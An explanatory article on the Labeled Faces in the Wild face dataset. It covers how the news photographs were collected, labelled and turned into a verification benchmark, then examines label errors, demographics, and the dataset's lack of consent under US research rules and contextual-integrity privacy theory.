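# Privacy and consent in machine learning with the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset

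## What Labeled Faces in the Wild is and how it was made

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a collection of 13,233 photographs of faces, each labeled with the name of the person it is supposed to show. A small group of computer scientists, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released it in 2007 so that researchers could test face recognition programs on the same pictures and compare results. The pictures came from online news, and the 5,749 people in them had no say in whether they were included. Researchers in the field use "in the wild" to describe photographs that were not staged for research. According to Harvey (2021), in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"*, LFW's success helped make this way of collecting faces normal, and researchers repeated it in dozens of later datasets.

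Earlier face datasets mostly came from research teams who took the photographs themselves. One of them, BioID, covers 23 people in a few offices and homes; a larger one, FERET, covers about 1,200. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the 2007 technical report that introduced the dataset, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues argue that staging variety is slow and that nobody knows what share of the subjects should wear sunglasses, have beards or smile. News photographs vary in these ways without anyone planning it. The group therefore chose pictures "not taken for the special purpose of face recognition by machine", which made the test more realistic but also meant that the people in them had been photographed for other reasons.

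### What a face dataset is for

A program that recognises faces has to learn which differences between two photographs matter. One person can look very different under stage lights and in daylight, and two strangers at the same press conference can look very similar. Nobody knows how to write rules that tell these cases apart, so developers collect photographs with names attached and adjust the program until its answers match the names. They then test it on named photographs of other people. A face dataset supplies the photographs for training, testing, or both.

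"Face recognition" covers two different tasks. Face verification compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. Face identification searches a stored collection of named faces, which researchers call a gallery, for the person shown in a photograph. That person may not be in the gallery.

Identification is harder than verification because each face in the gallery is another chance for a false match. Suppose a program wrongly accepts one in every thousand pairs of different people. An impostor at a passport gate would have a one in a thousand chance of getting through, but a search for the same face in a gallery of 10,000 other people would return about ten false matches. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a 2008 workshop paper about the dataset, Huang, Mattar and colleagues tested one older method on both tasks. It got 60% of pairs right, where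 guessing gets 50%. When it had to pick the right person out of 120, it succeeded 13% of the time, where guessing succeeds 0.8% of the time. The creators warn on the dataset's home page that verification results are a poor guide to identification results.

The early LFW documents use these terms differently. In 2007 and 2008 the creators called the one-to-one comparison "pair matching" and used "face verification" for the gallery search. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014), in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, an update to the test's rules, adopted the now usual meaning after colleagues in the field raised the issue.

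### How a program decides that two faces match

At its simplest, a verification program needs a function and a threshold. The function f takes two images, I and J, and returns a number that grows as the images become less alike. The program outputs "same" if f(I, J) is at or below the threshold θ, and "different" otherwise. Huang and Learned-Miller give a crude but complete example, in which f tallies the colours in each image and adds up the differences between the two tallies. This program uses no information specific to faces and would confuse any two people in similar clothes.

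Present-day systems replace the colour tally with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a face. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers train these networks. The network is trained to sort photographs of N people into N bins, one for each person. To do this well, it must compute similar numbers for different photographs of one person and dissimilar numbers for different people. Many training methods also require a margin, which means the network must place each face closer to its own bin than correct sorting requires. This pushes the embeddings of different people further apart. After training, developers discard the bins and keep the part of the network that computes the embedding, which also works on faces that were not in the training set.

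A program usually compares two embeddings by treating each as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle grows, so a high score means "same".

For each of the 12,000 images in LFW's main test, Wu and colleagues found the two most similar faces in MS1MV2, a cleaned-up version of a training set of scraped celebrity photographs. This gave 24,000 similarity scores. One cluster, below 0.5, came mostly from pairs of different people. Another, between 0.6 and 0.9, came mostly from different photographs of the same person, and a small group above 0.9 came from near-copies of the same photograph. A threshold around 0.5 would sort most of these pairs correctly, but not all, because changes in brightness and covered faces lowered the scores of some true matches.

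The developer chooses which mistakes to prefer when setting the threshold. Raising it makes the program accept fewer strangers but reject more genuine matches, and lowering it does the reverse.

### The Berkeley news pictures

The LFW photographs came from a collection of captioned news photographs that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began in February 2002 for its own research. (Harvey dates the collection to 2003, a year later than the group's own account.) In 2003, *Words and Pictures in the News*, by Edwards, White and Forsyth, reported that the group was collecting 800 to 1,500 pictures a day from Reuters and the Associated Press and already had more than 410,000. By 2004 the group had about half a million, gathered from Yahoo News over roughly two years, according to *Names and Faces in the News*, by Berg, Berg and colleagues.

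The captions were as valuable to the group as the pictures. An agency caption is about 55 words long, and its writer's first duty is to identify the people shown, by full name where possible. Edwards and colleagues noticed that just over half of the captions begin with a phrase identifying the central figure, followed by a present-tense verb such as "waves" or "arrives". This convention is meant for newspaper readers, but it also makes names easy for a machine to find.

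The Berkeley researchers wanted to attach those names to faces automatically. *Who's in the Picture?* (Berg, Berg and colleagues, 2004) uses the example of a Reuters photograph from Prague. Its caption describes John Furlong "(rear)", who led Vancouver's bid for the 2010 Winter Olympics, celebrating the win with compatriots on 2 July 2003. A face detector found two faces, and a program that looks for names found two strings in the caption, "John Furlong" and, mistakenly, "Winter Olympics". Each face can be matched with at most one name, and each name with at most one face, so there are seven possible assignments. The correct one gives Furlong's name to the second face and leaves the first face and "Winter Olympics" unmatched.

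The program scores every assignment by multiplying probabilities. Leaving out terms that are the same for all seven, the score of the right one is

P(pictured | context of "John Furlong") × P(face 2 | John Furlong) × [1 − P(pictured | context of "Winter Olympics")] × P(face 1).

The context terms depend on where a name appears in the caption. A name probably belongs to someone in the picture if it comes near the beginning, before a present-tense verb, or close to a marker such as "(L)" for left. It probably doesn't if it comes near the end or is followed directly by a preposition. The term for face 2 measures how well that face fits the other faces currently assigned to Furlong. Because those assignments are also guesses, the program picks the best assignment for every photograph, recomputes the probabilities from the result, and repeats.

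The detector extracted 44,773 large faces from half a million pictures. The group discarded faces it could not bring into a standard frontal position and faces whose captions yielded no name, which left 30,281. To measure accuracy, they named 1,000 randomly chosen faces by hand. Using appearance alone, the best version of the program labelled 67% of these correctly. Adding the caption cues raised this to 77%.

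Nearly one face in four was labeled wrong, which was impressive for a fully automatic method but poor for a set of labels. Large collections of realistic faces were scarce, though, and other researchers soon asked for this one, known informally as "Faces in the Wild". They found it full of wrong names and repeated pictures, and each group made its own cleaner subset. Huang and colleagues decided that the demand justified making a single, properly cleaned version.

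### From news picture to LFW file

LFW's creators went back to the raw Berkeley photographs and named the faces again by hand. The 77% figure therefore describes LFW's predecessor, not LFW itself. The two datasets are easy to confuse because their names are so similar.

The group began with a different face detector, a freely available version of the Viola-Jones detector. It slides windows of various sizes over the picture and runs quick tests for patterns of light and dark typical of a face, rejecting a window as soon as it fails a test. The version the group used looks for faces seen from the front, so LFW has few profiles and few faces seen from above or below.

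A human operator then looked at each region the detector had marked and discarded it if it was not a face, or if the operator could not name the person from the caption or "from general knowledge". In a photograph like the one from Prague, the operator could have kept Furlong, whom the caption names, and would have dropped the companion unless the operator recognised him or her. The rule favoured people who were named in captions or whom a computer scientist in Massachusetts would recognise.

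The group then tried to remove duplicates. News sites crop, shrink and recompress the same agency picture, so two copies can look identical but differ in every pixel. The group counted two images as duplicates if they judged that both came from the same original photograph. They kept pictures that different photographers had taken of the same celebrity at almost the same moment.

Each person in the dataset was supposed to have exactly one name. Captions sometimes used different names for the same person, such as "Bob McNamara" and "Robert McNamara", and in these cases the group used the most common form. Chinese names kept the family name first, as in "Hu Jintao", and some people, such as Madonna, have a one-word name. The name became part of the file name, so the tenth picture of the then US president is George_W_Bush_0010.jpg. Anyone who copies the file without renaming it also copies the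 name of the person pictured.

Last, a program cropped the picture. The detector's box usually cuts off part of the head, so the program made it 2.2 times as wide and as high, filled any area beyond the edge of the photograph with black, and resized the result to 250 by 250 pixels. The original box takes up only about a fifth of the finished picture. The rest is hair, collar, background and, in some pictures, other people. Under LFW's rules, the labelled face is the one that covers the central pixel, and users should ignore all others as "background". Furlong's companion, who was dropped for lack of a name, could still have ended up at the edge of Furlong's picture.

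The number of pictures per person varies widely. The average is 2.3, but 4,069 people have one picture and only 1,680 have two or more. George W. Bush has the most. The figures below come from the 2008 paper by Huang and colleagues, with one misprint corrected so that the column adds up.

| Pictures per person | People | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,069 | 4,069 |
| 2–5 | 1,369 | 3,739 |
| 6–10 | 168 | 1,251 |
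| 11–20 | 86 | 1,251 |
| 21–30 | 25 | 613 |
| 31–80 | 27 | 1,170 |
| Over 80 | 5 | 1,140 |
| Total | 5,749 | 13,233 |

The Berkeley group had expected this uneven distribution and welcomed it. In *Names and Faces*, a longer account of their work, Berg, Berg and colleagues placed a picture of President Bush beside one of a doctor in an Israeli hospital holding up a fork that a patient had swallowed. They explained that presidents appear repeatedly while most people appear once or a few times, much as an airport camera records the same guards every day and most travellers once.

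### The test: pairs of people never seen before

LFW's creators built it mainly for the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. In every split of the data, nobody in the test part appears in the training part, so a program has to learn to tell any two people apart instead of learning what particular people, such as George W. Bush, look like. That skill also applies to people who are in no dataset. The program must also judge each pair without using information from the other test pairs.

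A program tuned on the same data used to test it will score better than it should. The creators therefore arranged the pictures in two "Views". View 1, for development, has 2,200 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs. Half are matched (two pictures of the same person) and half are mismatched. Researchers may use View 1 as often as they like to try out designs and settings, including the threshold.

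View 2 is for the final score, and ideally a researcher uses it only once. It has 6,000 pairs in ten subsets, each with 300 matched and 300 mismatched pairs. The researcher trains the program from scratch on nine subsets, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every subset has been the test set once. If pᵢ is the percentage of correct answers on subset i, the reported accuracy is the mean, μ̂ = (p₁ + … + p₁₀)/10. The researcher also reports the standard error, σ̂/√10, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the ten results. The standard error shows roughly how far the mean might move by chance.

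This arrangement relies a good deal on trust. Huang and colleagues agreed that a secret test set would be safer but decided against one for practical reasons, so the answers to View 2 have been public from the start. The two Views also share some pictures, so a program that stored all of View 1 could recognise part of View 2 from memory. The creators pointed this out, but they judged the bias small and preferred to have more data in each View.

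A program chose the pairs of pictures used in the test. For a matched pair, it picked a person at random from those with at least two pictures, then two of that person's pictures. Each of those people was equally likely to be picked, however many pictures they had. For a mismatched pair, it picked two people at random and one picture of each. The 4,069 people with only one picture can therefore appear only in mismatched pairs.

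Researchers may train with or without the names. In "image-restricted" training, they discard the names and keep only the label for each given pair, "matched" or "mismatched". In "unrestricted" training, they may use the names to make more pairs. Suppose the training set contains pictures 10 and 12 of George W. Bush as one matched pair and pictures 42 and 50 as another. Researchers who use the names can also pair 10 with 42, 10 with 50, 12 with 42 and 12 with 50. Without the names, they cannot easily tell that the two pairs show the same man. Because the extra pairs are an advantage, the creators asked everyone to state which method they had used. Even so, comparing two faces does not require names in training or testing, and a version of LFW that replaced the names with numbers would have served the task equally well.

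Researchers soon wanted to train on far more pictures than LFW contains. In 2014 Huang and Learned-Miller replaced the two sets of rules with six, which differ mainly in what outside material they allow. All six forbid training on pictures of anyone who appears in the test set being used.

Many researchers have broken that rule, probably without knowing it. When Wu and colleagues had people check the 24,000 comparisons described above, they found that 2,009 people from the LFW test, 47% of the total, were also in the MS1MV2 training set. They then trained six recognition methods with and without the shared people. Once some faulty labels were repaired, including the shared people raised average accuracy on LFW and two harder tests built on the same people by between 0.01 and 0.13 percentage points. On LFW alone, it raised accuracy for some methods and lowered it for others. So the overlap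 has done little to inflate LFW scores. It matters more for the people themselves, because almost half of those in the test also appear in a second collection, which other researchers scraped separately.

### Faces under the wrong name

Naming the faces by hand did not remove every mistake. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which uses LFW to show how the makers of a dataset might document it, points out that if the original news caption was wrong, the label is wrong too, however careful the operator was.

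The creators list the errors they know of on the Labeled Faces in the Wild home page, in about twenty entries. The fourth picture labeled Recep Tayyip Erdogan shows Abdullah Gul, another Turkish politician. One picture labeled as the racing driver Michael Schumacher shows his teammate Rubens Barrichello. The skiers Anja Paerson and Janica Kostelic each have a picture of the other under their name. These people would often have appeared in the same photograph or caption, so the most likely explanation is that a caption named both and somebody attached the wrong name. Other entries note that "Jim OBrien" covers two different men and that "Wang Nan" and "Nan Wang" are the same person.

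Most of these errors don't affect the test, because a mismatched pair with a misnamed face nearly always still shows two different people. The errors that matter are mainly in matched pairs. The home page gives a count of six wrong matched pairs in View 2 but lists seven; the creators added two of them in 2017 and 2018 and may not have updated the count. With seven wrong answers in the key, a flawless program would score 99.88%, not far above what good programs already reach. *DeepVisage (2017)* reported an accuracy of 99.62% for its own system, then noted that three of the supposed mistakes were labelling errors and that the true figure was 99.67%.

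The creators left the known errors in place and ask users not to correct them, so that results stay comparable. Earlier programs were tested with the errors included, and a later program tested on a corrected version would have a small unearned advantage. This is sound for a benchmark, since keeping the test stable matters more than a tenth of a percentage point.

It is a worse policy when the names themselves matter. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition (2021)* found wrong names, single people split across several spellings and different people merged under one label in LFW and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The paper describes such errors as especially harmful when the pictures serve as a gallery. A program that searches a faulty gallery can find the right face and still report the wrong person.

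The list of errors is probably incomplete, since the creators were still adding to it more than ten years after the release. Mistakes are probably hardest to spot among the 4,069 people with one picture, because there is no other picture under the same name to compare it with. In January 2018 the creators added an entry for the second picture labeled as the actress Debra Messing, which shows a different woman. That woman's name does not appear in LFW, although every full copy of the dataset contains her face.

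## Who is pictured and whether they consented

Many students first meet LFW through scikit-learn, a free machine learning library. Its documentation page *The Labeled Faces in the Wild face recognition dataset* describes the contents as "pictures of famous people collected over the internet". *Clustering Millions of Faces by Identity* (2016), a paper on sorting large collections of faces, says LFW came from searches for "celebrities and public figures". If that were right, the lack of consent would look less serious, because people who seek attention have less reason to complain when others look at them.

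Huang and colleagues, who created Labeled Faces in the Wild, report that they started with news pictures the Berkeley group had already saved. They kept a face if a detector found it and an operator could name the person. Nobody searched for particular people.

### Famous people and people in the news once

The README file of Labeled Faces in the Wild lists 530 pictures of George W. Bush, which is 4% of the dataset. Six other people have at least 70 each: Colin Powell, Tony Blair, Donald Rumsfeld, Gerhard Schröder, Ariel Sharon and Hugo Chávez. These seven political leaders account for 1,288 pictures, almost a tenth of the total. scikit-learn lets users leave out people with few pictures, and its usual example sets the minimum at 70, so a student who follows the example sees only these seven leaders. This may be one reason the "famous people" description has lasted.

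The 4,069 people with only one picture are 71% of the people in LFW, and their pictures are 31% of the total. Even careful readers can overlook them. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of 133 face datasets made between 1976 and 2019, gives the number of faces in LFW as 1,680, which counts only the people with two or more pictures.

LFW averages 2.3 pictures per person. PubFig, a dataset built by researchers at Columbia University that really does consist of public figures, has far more. Columbia University's *Development Set (60 people)* describes the part meant for trying out programs, which has 16,597 pictures of 60 people, or about 277 each.

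A well-known novelist or actor could easily have only one picture in LFW, because the Berkeley collection covered about two years of news, the detector missed most faces turned to the side, and the creators removed duplicates. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the 4,069 people with only one picture by occupation or by why they were in the news.

A researcher could count the famous people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, without printing anybody's name, by checking the dataset's list of names against a fixed standard of fame. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a far larger scraped dataset called CommonPool, used a list of about 48,000 living people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. Common names would cause some false matches, but the count would still be better than the present guesswork.

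For now, the evidence that LFW includes private people is indirect. News agency captions have to name witnesses and contest winners as well as ministers, and the Berkeley group's example of someone who appears once was a hospital doctor. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the people in the LFW test were missing from MS1MV2, even though it derives from Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, whose makers used "celebrity" loosely enough to include many private people. This suggests that some of the missing people were not well known, but the comparison is rough because MS1MV2 covers only some of the names Microsoft started with, and a famous person could be missing by chance.

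One labelling error also suggests that some of the people pictured were not well known. According to the change history of Labeled Faces in the Wild, the creators did not record that "Jim OBrien" was two men until August 2011, almost four years after the release. Thousands of researchers would hardly have overlooked the error if the men had been well known.

"People in the news" is therefore a fair description of LFW. Many of the pictures show famous people, but most of the people in the dataset are probably not famous.

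### Age, sex and race

The dataset's creators did not record anyone's age, sex or race. Gebru and colleagues reprint estimates that Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University published in 2014. Han and Jain had three crowd workers judge the person's age, sex and race from each picture.

| Group, as crowd workers judged it | Share |
|---|---|
| Men | 77.5% |
| Women | 22.5% |
| White | 83.5% |
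| Black | 8.47% |
| Asian | 8.03% |
| Aged 0–20 | 1.57% |
| Aged 21–40 | 31.63% |
| Aged 41–60 | 45.58% |
| Aged 61 and over | 21.2% |

These figures reflect how people looked to strangers, not how they would describe themselves, and the workers could choose from only three racial categories. It is also slightly unclear whether the percentages are shares of images or of subjects, because Gebru and colleagues describe them both ways. The difference matters because one white man in his fifties appears in 4% of the images. The percentages seem more likely to be shares of images, in which case the youngest group has about 208 pictures.

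That group runs up to the age of 20, so it mixes children with young adults, and the figures don't separate the two. The creators acknowledge on the home page that LFW contains "very few children, no babies" and few people over 80. A parent would normally have to consent for the few children who do appear, and nobody asked the parents either.

The LFW home page has several warnings about groups that the dataset covers poorly. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), a paper on the ethics of image datasets, treats the addition of these warnings as a sign of growing openness in the field. The warnings are about accuracy, and caution companies against assuming that a program that does well on LFW will work for everyone. They don't cover whether the people pictured agreed to be in the dataset.

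Fixing the imbalance can make the consent problem worse, because the quickest way to add women, children or members of a missing ethnic group is to scrape more photos of them. Raji and Fried found cases in which efforts to increase diversity led to what they consider privacy violations. Their clearest example is LFW+, an extension of LFW for which researchers gathered pictures of children through image searches.

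### What the LFW datasheet records

Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document in which its makers answer standard questions about its origin, contents and proper use. They wrote one for LFW as an example, though they had not made the dataset. They first circulated the proposal in March 2018, more than ten years after LFW was released. They chose LFW largely because they considered its documentation "exemplary", so they could answer most of the questions from published sources.

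Some of the answers read as if the creators wrote them, as in a reference to "the images that we used", but the creators did not. "Unknown" means that the published sources did not settle a question, though someone may have known the answer.

The answer to whether the people pictured consented is "No". The reason given is that they had all appeared in news sources, so the pictures and captions "are already public". The answer to whether anyone notified them is "Unknown", but a later answer makes clear that nobody did. It explains that they had no way to revoke consent because nobody had explicitly informed them that their images were going into a dataset.

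Gebru and colleagues wrote "Unknown" for ethical review and for any analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it. They found no limit on how long anyone may keep the pictures. The dataset had no licence, and the newspapers kept the copyright.

The datasheet uses the argument that the material was already public to support its answers on consent, confidentiality, sensitive data and harm, where it describes the risk as "minimal". The argument fits the question about confidentiality, since news photographs are certainly not confidential. It fits the question about sensitive data less well, because information can be sensitive without being secret. That question gives racial or ethnic origin as an example, and crowd workers had judged the race of the person in every picture. Gebru and colleagues printed the totals in the same document.

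They may not have given these answers much thought, since the datasheet was a demonstration. They do advise against using LFW for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement. They report that an early version of the questions had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, which they dropped because product teams at technology companies tended to leave it unanswered. They moved the questions about consent among the routine ones on data collection, where people were more likely to answer them.

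### Why US research rules did not require consent

The entry for ethical review is "Unknown", but review was probably not required. LFW had a grant from the US National Science Foundation, whose grants for research on people are subject to the Common Rule, a set of regulations that most federal agencies share. The Common Rule generally requires approval from a review board at the researcher's institution and informed consent from the people studied. But these requirements apply only to research on "human subjects", and the definition depends on how the researcher gets the data.

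Under the US Common Rule, a living person counts as a human subject if a researcher interacts or intervenes with them, or obtains identifiable private information about them. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. A captioned photograph on Yahoo News meets neither description. The version of the rule in force in 2007 also exempted studies of existing records that were publicly available, and the current version has a similar exemption. So LFW's creators could have followed every rule that applied to them without asking anybody in the pictures for consent.

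The exemption is based on the idea that a record causes harm when it becomes public, so studying it afterwards adds little. This makes good sense for a historian reading old newspapers, but it applies less well to named faces. Once someone has collected thousands of them from the news and sorted them by person, a program can use them as reference pictures, which it could not do with the same faces scattered across a news site.

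Under the rules, photographing volunteers counts as interacting with them, so review and consent apply. Setting up cameras to film people can also bring a project under review. Researchers at Duke University had an approved protocol for Duke MTMC, a dataset of surveillance video of students. *An Ethical Highlighter* recounts that they later acknowledged breaking the protocol by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections. In 2007, a research group would therefore have faced more paperwork to photograph 50 volunteers than to download pictures of 5,749 people without their knowledge.

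Lyons (2020) argues in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* that researchers who acquire personal data, including photographs, must tell people how they will use and share it and must obtain their voluntary agreement beforehand. This principle is broader than the US rules. Lyons says that offering to remove someone's picture later, as IBM did for its own face dataset, is no substitute for prior agreement. LFW fails this standard regardless of what the regulations allowed.

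### From volunteers to found pictures

Before LFW, many researchers collected pictures of faces by recruiting people and photographing them. The best-known dataset made this way is FERET, which the US Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) funded with $6.5 million. Raji and Fried describe 15 photography sessions between August 1993 and July 1996. The dataset began with 2,413 pictures of 856 people and grew to 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people. If all the money had gone to photography, the spending would have been about $5,400 per person.

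Lyons reports that an ethics committee oversaw FERET and that the people photographed gave informed consent. Anyone who wants the pictures must sign an application and may use them only for non-commercial research. According to the report that Raji and Fried quote, NIST's 2000 test of commercial face recognition products also used pictures of people who had consented. They were unpaid volunteers who had been told the purpose, and the organisers collected the data anonymously.

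Not everybody in the early datasets had volunteered. In 1964 Woodrow Bledsoe, who made the first attempt at face recognition by computer, matched a photograph against a book of mugshots. The table of earlier datasets in Huang and colleagues' report includes a NIST collection of mugshots of 1,573 people, more than FERET has. NIST's product test later used a State Department archive of visa photographs from Mexico, and by 2013 the test had grown from about 1,462 people to 14.4 million. People under arrest or applying for a visa probably could not have refused.

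FERET's volunteers were also helping to develop face recognition technology for use on people who had not volunteered. Raji and Fried write that by 1996 US officials valued the face as a means of tracking and identifying people without their active participation. FERET's subjects could at least choose whether to contribute to that.

LFW made it respectable for university researchers to build face datasets without recruiting subjects. Huang and colleagues list an older dataset from the web, Caltech 10000 Web Faces, although Raji and Fried call LFW the first. The older collection had no names and was meant for finding faces, not recognising them. Many scraped datasets soon followed LFW. Face datasets, scraped or not, were also getting larger. By Raji and Fried's count, the average was 11,250 pictures for those made between 1996 and 2007, 46,308 for those made between 2007 and 2014, and about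 2.6 million after that, though a few enormous collections account for much of the last figure.

Raji and Fried argue that obtaining consent on this scale became "unmanageable". Some researchers responded by sharing links instead of pictures, others by restricting access, and others by collecting only pictures of celebrities and public figures. People now mistakenly attribute this last precaution to LFW. Many researchers took no precautions. In Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*, Harvey observes that dataset makers rarely sought consent, and that some who did still included people who had not given it.

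### Whether publication settles the matter

The datasheet's defence is that the pictures were already public. This has merit, because anyone with an internet connection could have seen the same faces and names on a news site, and most of the people must have known that a photographer was there. Collecting the pictures did not involve breaking into anything or revealing secrets.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who later co-wrote *An Ethical Highlighter*, developed the best-known reply to arguments of this kind. In her theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness but may not tell the patient's employer, even though neither the specialist nor the employer already knew about it.

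Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. She presumes that a new practice is a violation if it changes any of these in a way the setting's norms do not allow. Defenders of the practice can overcome this presumption by showing that it serves the setting's purposes, or other important values, better than the old practice did.

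Applied to LFW, the comparison looks like this.

| | News photograph | LFW file |
|---|---|---|
| About | The person in the caption | The same person |
| Sender | Photographer, agency and news site | University researchers |
| Recipient | People reading the news | Anyone who downloads the dataset |
| Information | A whole picture, with a caption explaining the event | A cropped face with a name |
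| Terms | Publication as news, under copyright | Free download, with no licence and no limit on use |

When a news photograph becomes part of LFW, the most important change may be the loss of information about the event. A newspaper can justify showing a stranger's face because readers have an interest in what happened and the face is part of the story. LFW keeps the face and the name but leaves out the caption and most of the scene, the context that had made publication reasonable.

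The dataset also makes people easier to find. A reader in 2003 would have seen most of these pictures only by following the day's news. On LFW's home page, visitors can browse the people by first name, last name or number of pictures. Five separate alphabetical pages list the people who have only one picture.

There are good objections to using the theory this way. Norms for news photographs are loose, and biographers, textbook publishers and documentary makers have long reused old pictures without tracing everyone in them. Few people find this improper. A defender of LFW could add that its intended use is unusually harmless, because a researcher runs a program over 6,000 pairs of photographs, reports its accuracy as a percentage, and may never look at any of the faces.

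The objection that photographs are often reused is weaker than it seems, because a biographer or documentary maker still uses the picture as a record of what happened, while LFW uses it as a measurement of somebody's body. The objection that the use is harmless is stronger. If LFW had only ever been used to calculate accuracy scores, the presumption against it might be fairly easy to overcome, but its terms don't restrict users to that. Other terms were possible. Raji and Fried describe a dataset of Iranian faces whose makers included women but forbade public display of their pictures.

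The theory depends on shared expectations, so it matters what ordinary people think about such reuse. There is little evidence on this, and nobody seems to have asked the people in LFW. Harvey cites reporters at the *New York Times* who traced several people in MegaFace, a dataset made from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and found most of them disturbed by what had happened to their pictures. A few interviews are not enough to establish a norm, and people who post family snapshots may feel differently from people in the news.

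### Public figures, research benefit and practicality

*An Ethical Highlighter* identifies a common assumption among dataset makers that "public persons" give up their right to privacy. This is roughly true of the seven leaders with the most pictures. A head of government can't expect to control photographs of official life, because voters, critics and historians need them. That is a reason to let people see and discuss the pictures. It is less clearly a reason to let engineers use them to tune a recognition program, which does nothing to hold a leader to account. Still, Bush lost very little by being in LFW, since anyone could have gathered hundreds of pictures of a sitting president in an afternoon. Being a public figure made the harm small in such cases, but it isn't evidence of consent.

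The argument is much weaker for someone who was in the news once. A witness to an accident or a relative of a soldier does not choose to become newsworthy, and the public's interest in them rarely outlasts the story. Even if fame could stand in for consent, LFW's creators had no test for telling these people from public figures. The operator had to decide only whether a face had a name, so nobody checked whether the person had a public role.

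Another defence is that the research was worth doing. In October 2019, LFW's creators received an award at a leading computer vision conference for their service to the field. A shared test lets researchers compare methods fairly. Harvey, a critic of these datasets, points out that Google and Facebook were building private face collections far larger than any university's, and that open datasets allowed outsiders to take part. *An Ethical Highlighter* lists uses that most people would welcome, such as describing pictures for people who cannot see them or measuring who appears in the media.

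These are good reasons for having public datasets of people, but they do not show that this one needed to include names. Numbers would have served the test just as well and removed the most obvious means of identifying people, although anyone who knew the people pictured could still have recognized their faces. In the US, the revised Common Rule now lets a review board waive consent for research with identifiable information only if the research could not practicably be done with the information in a non-identifiable form. That condition did not exist in 2007 and would not have applied to public photographs anyway, but it is reasonable to ask whether LFW would have met it.

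The benefits and risks also fall on different people. Researchers, companies and perhaps the public gain from better face recognition. The people pictured gain no more than anyone else, but they bear any risk from being in the collection. In medicine, this imbalance is one of the main reasons for requiring consent. Gebru and colleagues draw the same comparison, noting that modern rules for drug trials came about after doctors had grossly mistreated people who never agreed to take part.

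Writing to 5,749 people in dozens of countries to ask for consent, when many were known only from a caption, would have been close to impossible for four researchers with a small grant. They faced this difficulty because they had chosen to use pictures of people they had no contact with. FERET's organisers, with a far larger budget, managed to ask 1,199 people for consent.

LFW's creators wanted natural variety, which a studio doesn't provide. The creators of UnConstrained College Students, a dataset made with a long-range camera on a Colorado campus, went further and presented the students' unawareness of the camera as an advantage. People do behave differently when they know they are taking part in a study, but that is no reason not to ask for permission to use a picture after it has been taken. Raji and Fried found datasets for which people had donated pictures of their faces, sometimes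 for payment. Donated holiday and wedding photographs can be as varied as news pictures, though collecting them from thousands of people would have been slow in 2007.

Impracticality may explain why the creators did not ask everyone for consent in advance, but it does not explain why they offered no procedure for the few who might find out and object.

### Change of purpose and the means to withdraw

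Some people in LFW, such as actors at premieres and politicians at press conferences, had agreed to the original photograph, but they were agreeing to publicity for a film or a policy. *An Ethical Highlighter* warns that people who consent to appear in a dataset are not consenting to everything others may do with it, and the people in LFW had not consented even to the dataset. Meredith Whittaker, then co-director of the AI Now Institute, made a similar point about Flickr photographs in Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*. She said people had agreed to share their photographs when the internet was a different place, and now found themselves helping to train systems that others could use against their communities.

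Pictures taken with consent can still be used in ways that the people in them did not agree to. Lyons helped to make JAFFE, a set of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions, for research on how people perceive emotion. Computer scientists later began using it to train and test programs, which its makers had not planned. In 2019 and 2020, two art exhibitions in Milan and Paris displayed pictures from JAFFE and FERET without permission from the people in them. Visitors photographed the displays, and a picture clearly showing one of the JAFFE women, by then a professional with a public profile, went on sale at Getty Images. Lyons, who has a stake in the matter, reports that the woman was shocked and that it took several days of emails and phone calls to get Getty to remove the picture.

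The women's consent still mattered after the exhibitions broke its terms, because those terms gave Lyons grounds to complain. The women also had someone who knew them looking after their interests. A person who found their own face from LFW on a gallery wall could not point to a broken promise, because nobody had promised the people in LFW anything.

Withdrawing people from a benchmark is difficult for the same reason the creators left known errors in place. Deleting one person's pictures could remove pairs from the test, and later scores would then rest on slightly different data. For most of the 4,069 people with only one picture, the effect would be tiny, since another person could replace them in mismatched pairs. Most of the people with the weakest claim to be public figures are in this group.

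### The photographer's permission and the subject's

Discussions of scraped pictures often confuse two kinds of permission. A photographer or an agency owns the copyright in a picture and can allow others to copy it. The person in the picture usually owns nothing, and can only agree or refuse to let others use their likeness or personal data. Lyons points out that copyright exceptions such as fair use, and open licences such as those from Creative Commons, deal only with copyright. Harvey makes the same complaint about Creative Commons and recommends against using its licences for any picture with people in it.

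Even the copyright status of LFW's photographs is doubtful. Gebru and colleagues found no licence from the newspapers, only a request that users cite the 2007 report. PubFig's creators, by contrast, distribute a list of web addresses and tell users that copyright prevents them from sharing the pictures themselves. This protects photographers but not the people pictured, because anyone can still download the pictures from those addresses.

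Recent research on consent can easily leave out the people pictured. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied consent in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion pairs of pictures and text. They define consent as permission from whoever owns or hosts the data. Because ownership is hard to trace online, they treat whoever put the picture on a web page as its owner, and they assume that this person respected the copyright and passed on no more permission than they had. Their analysis includes the dataset's curator, its user, the data owner and the data host, but not the person in the photograph.

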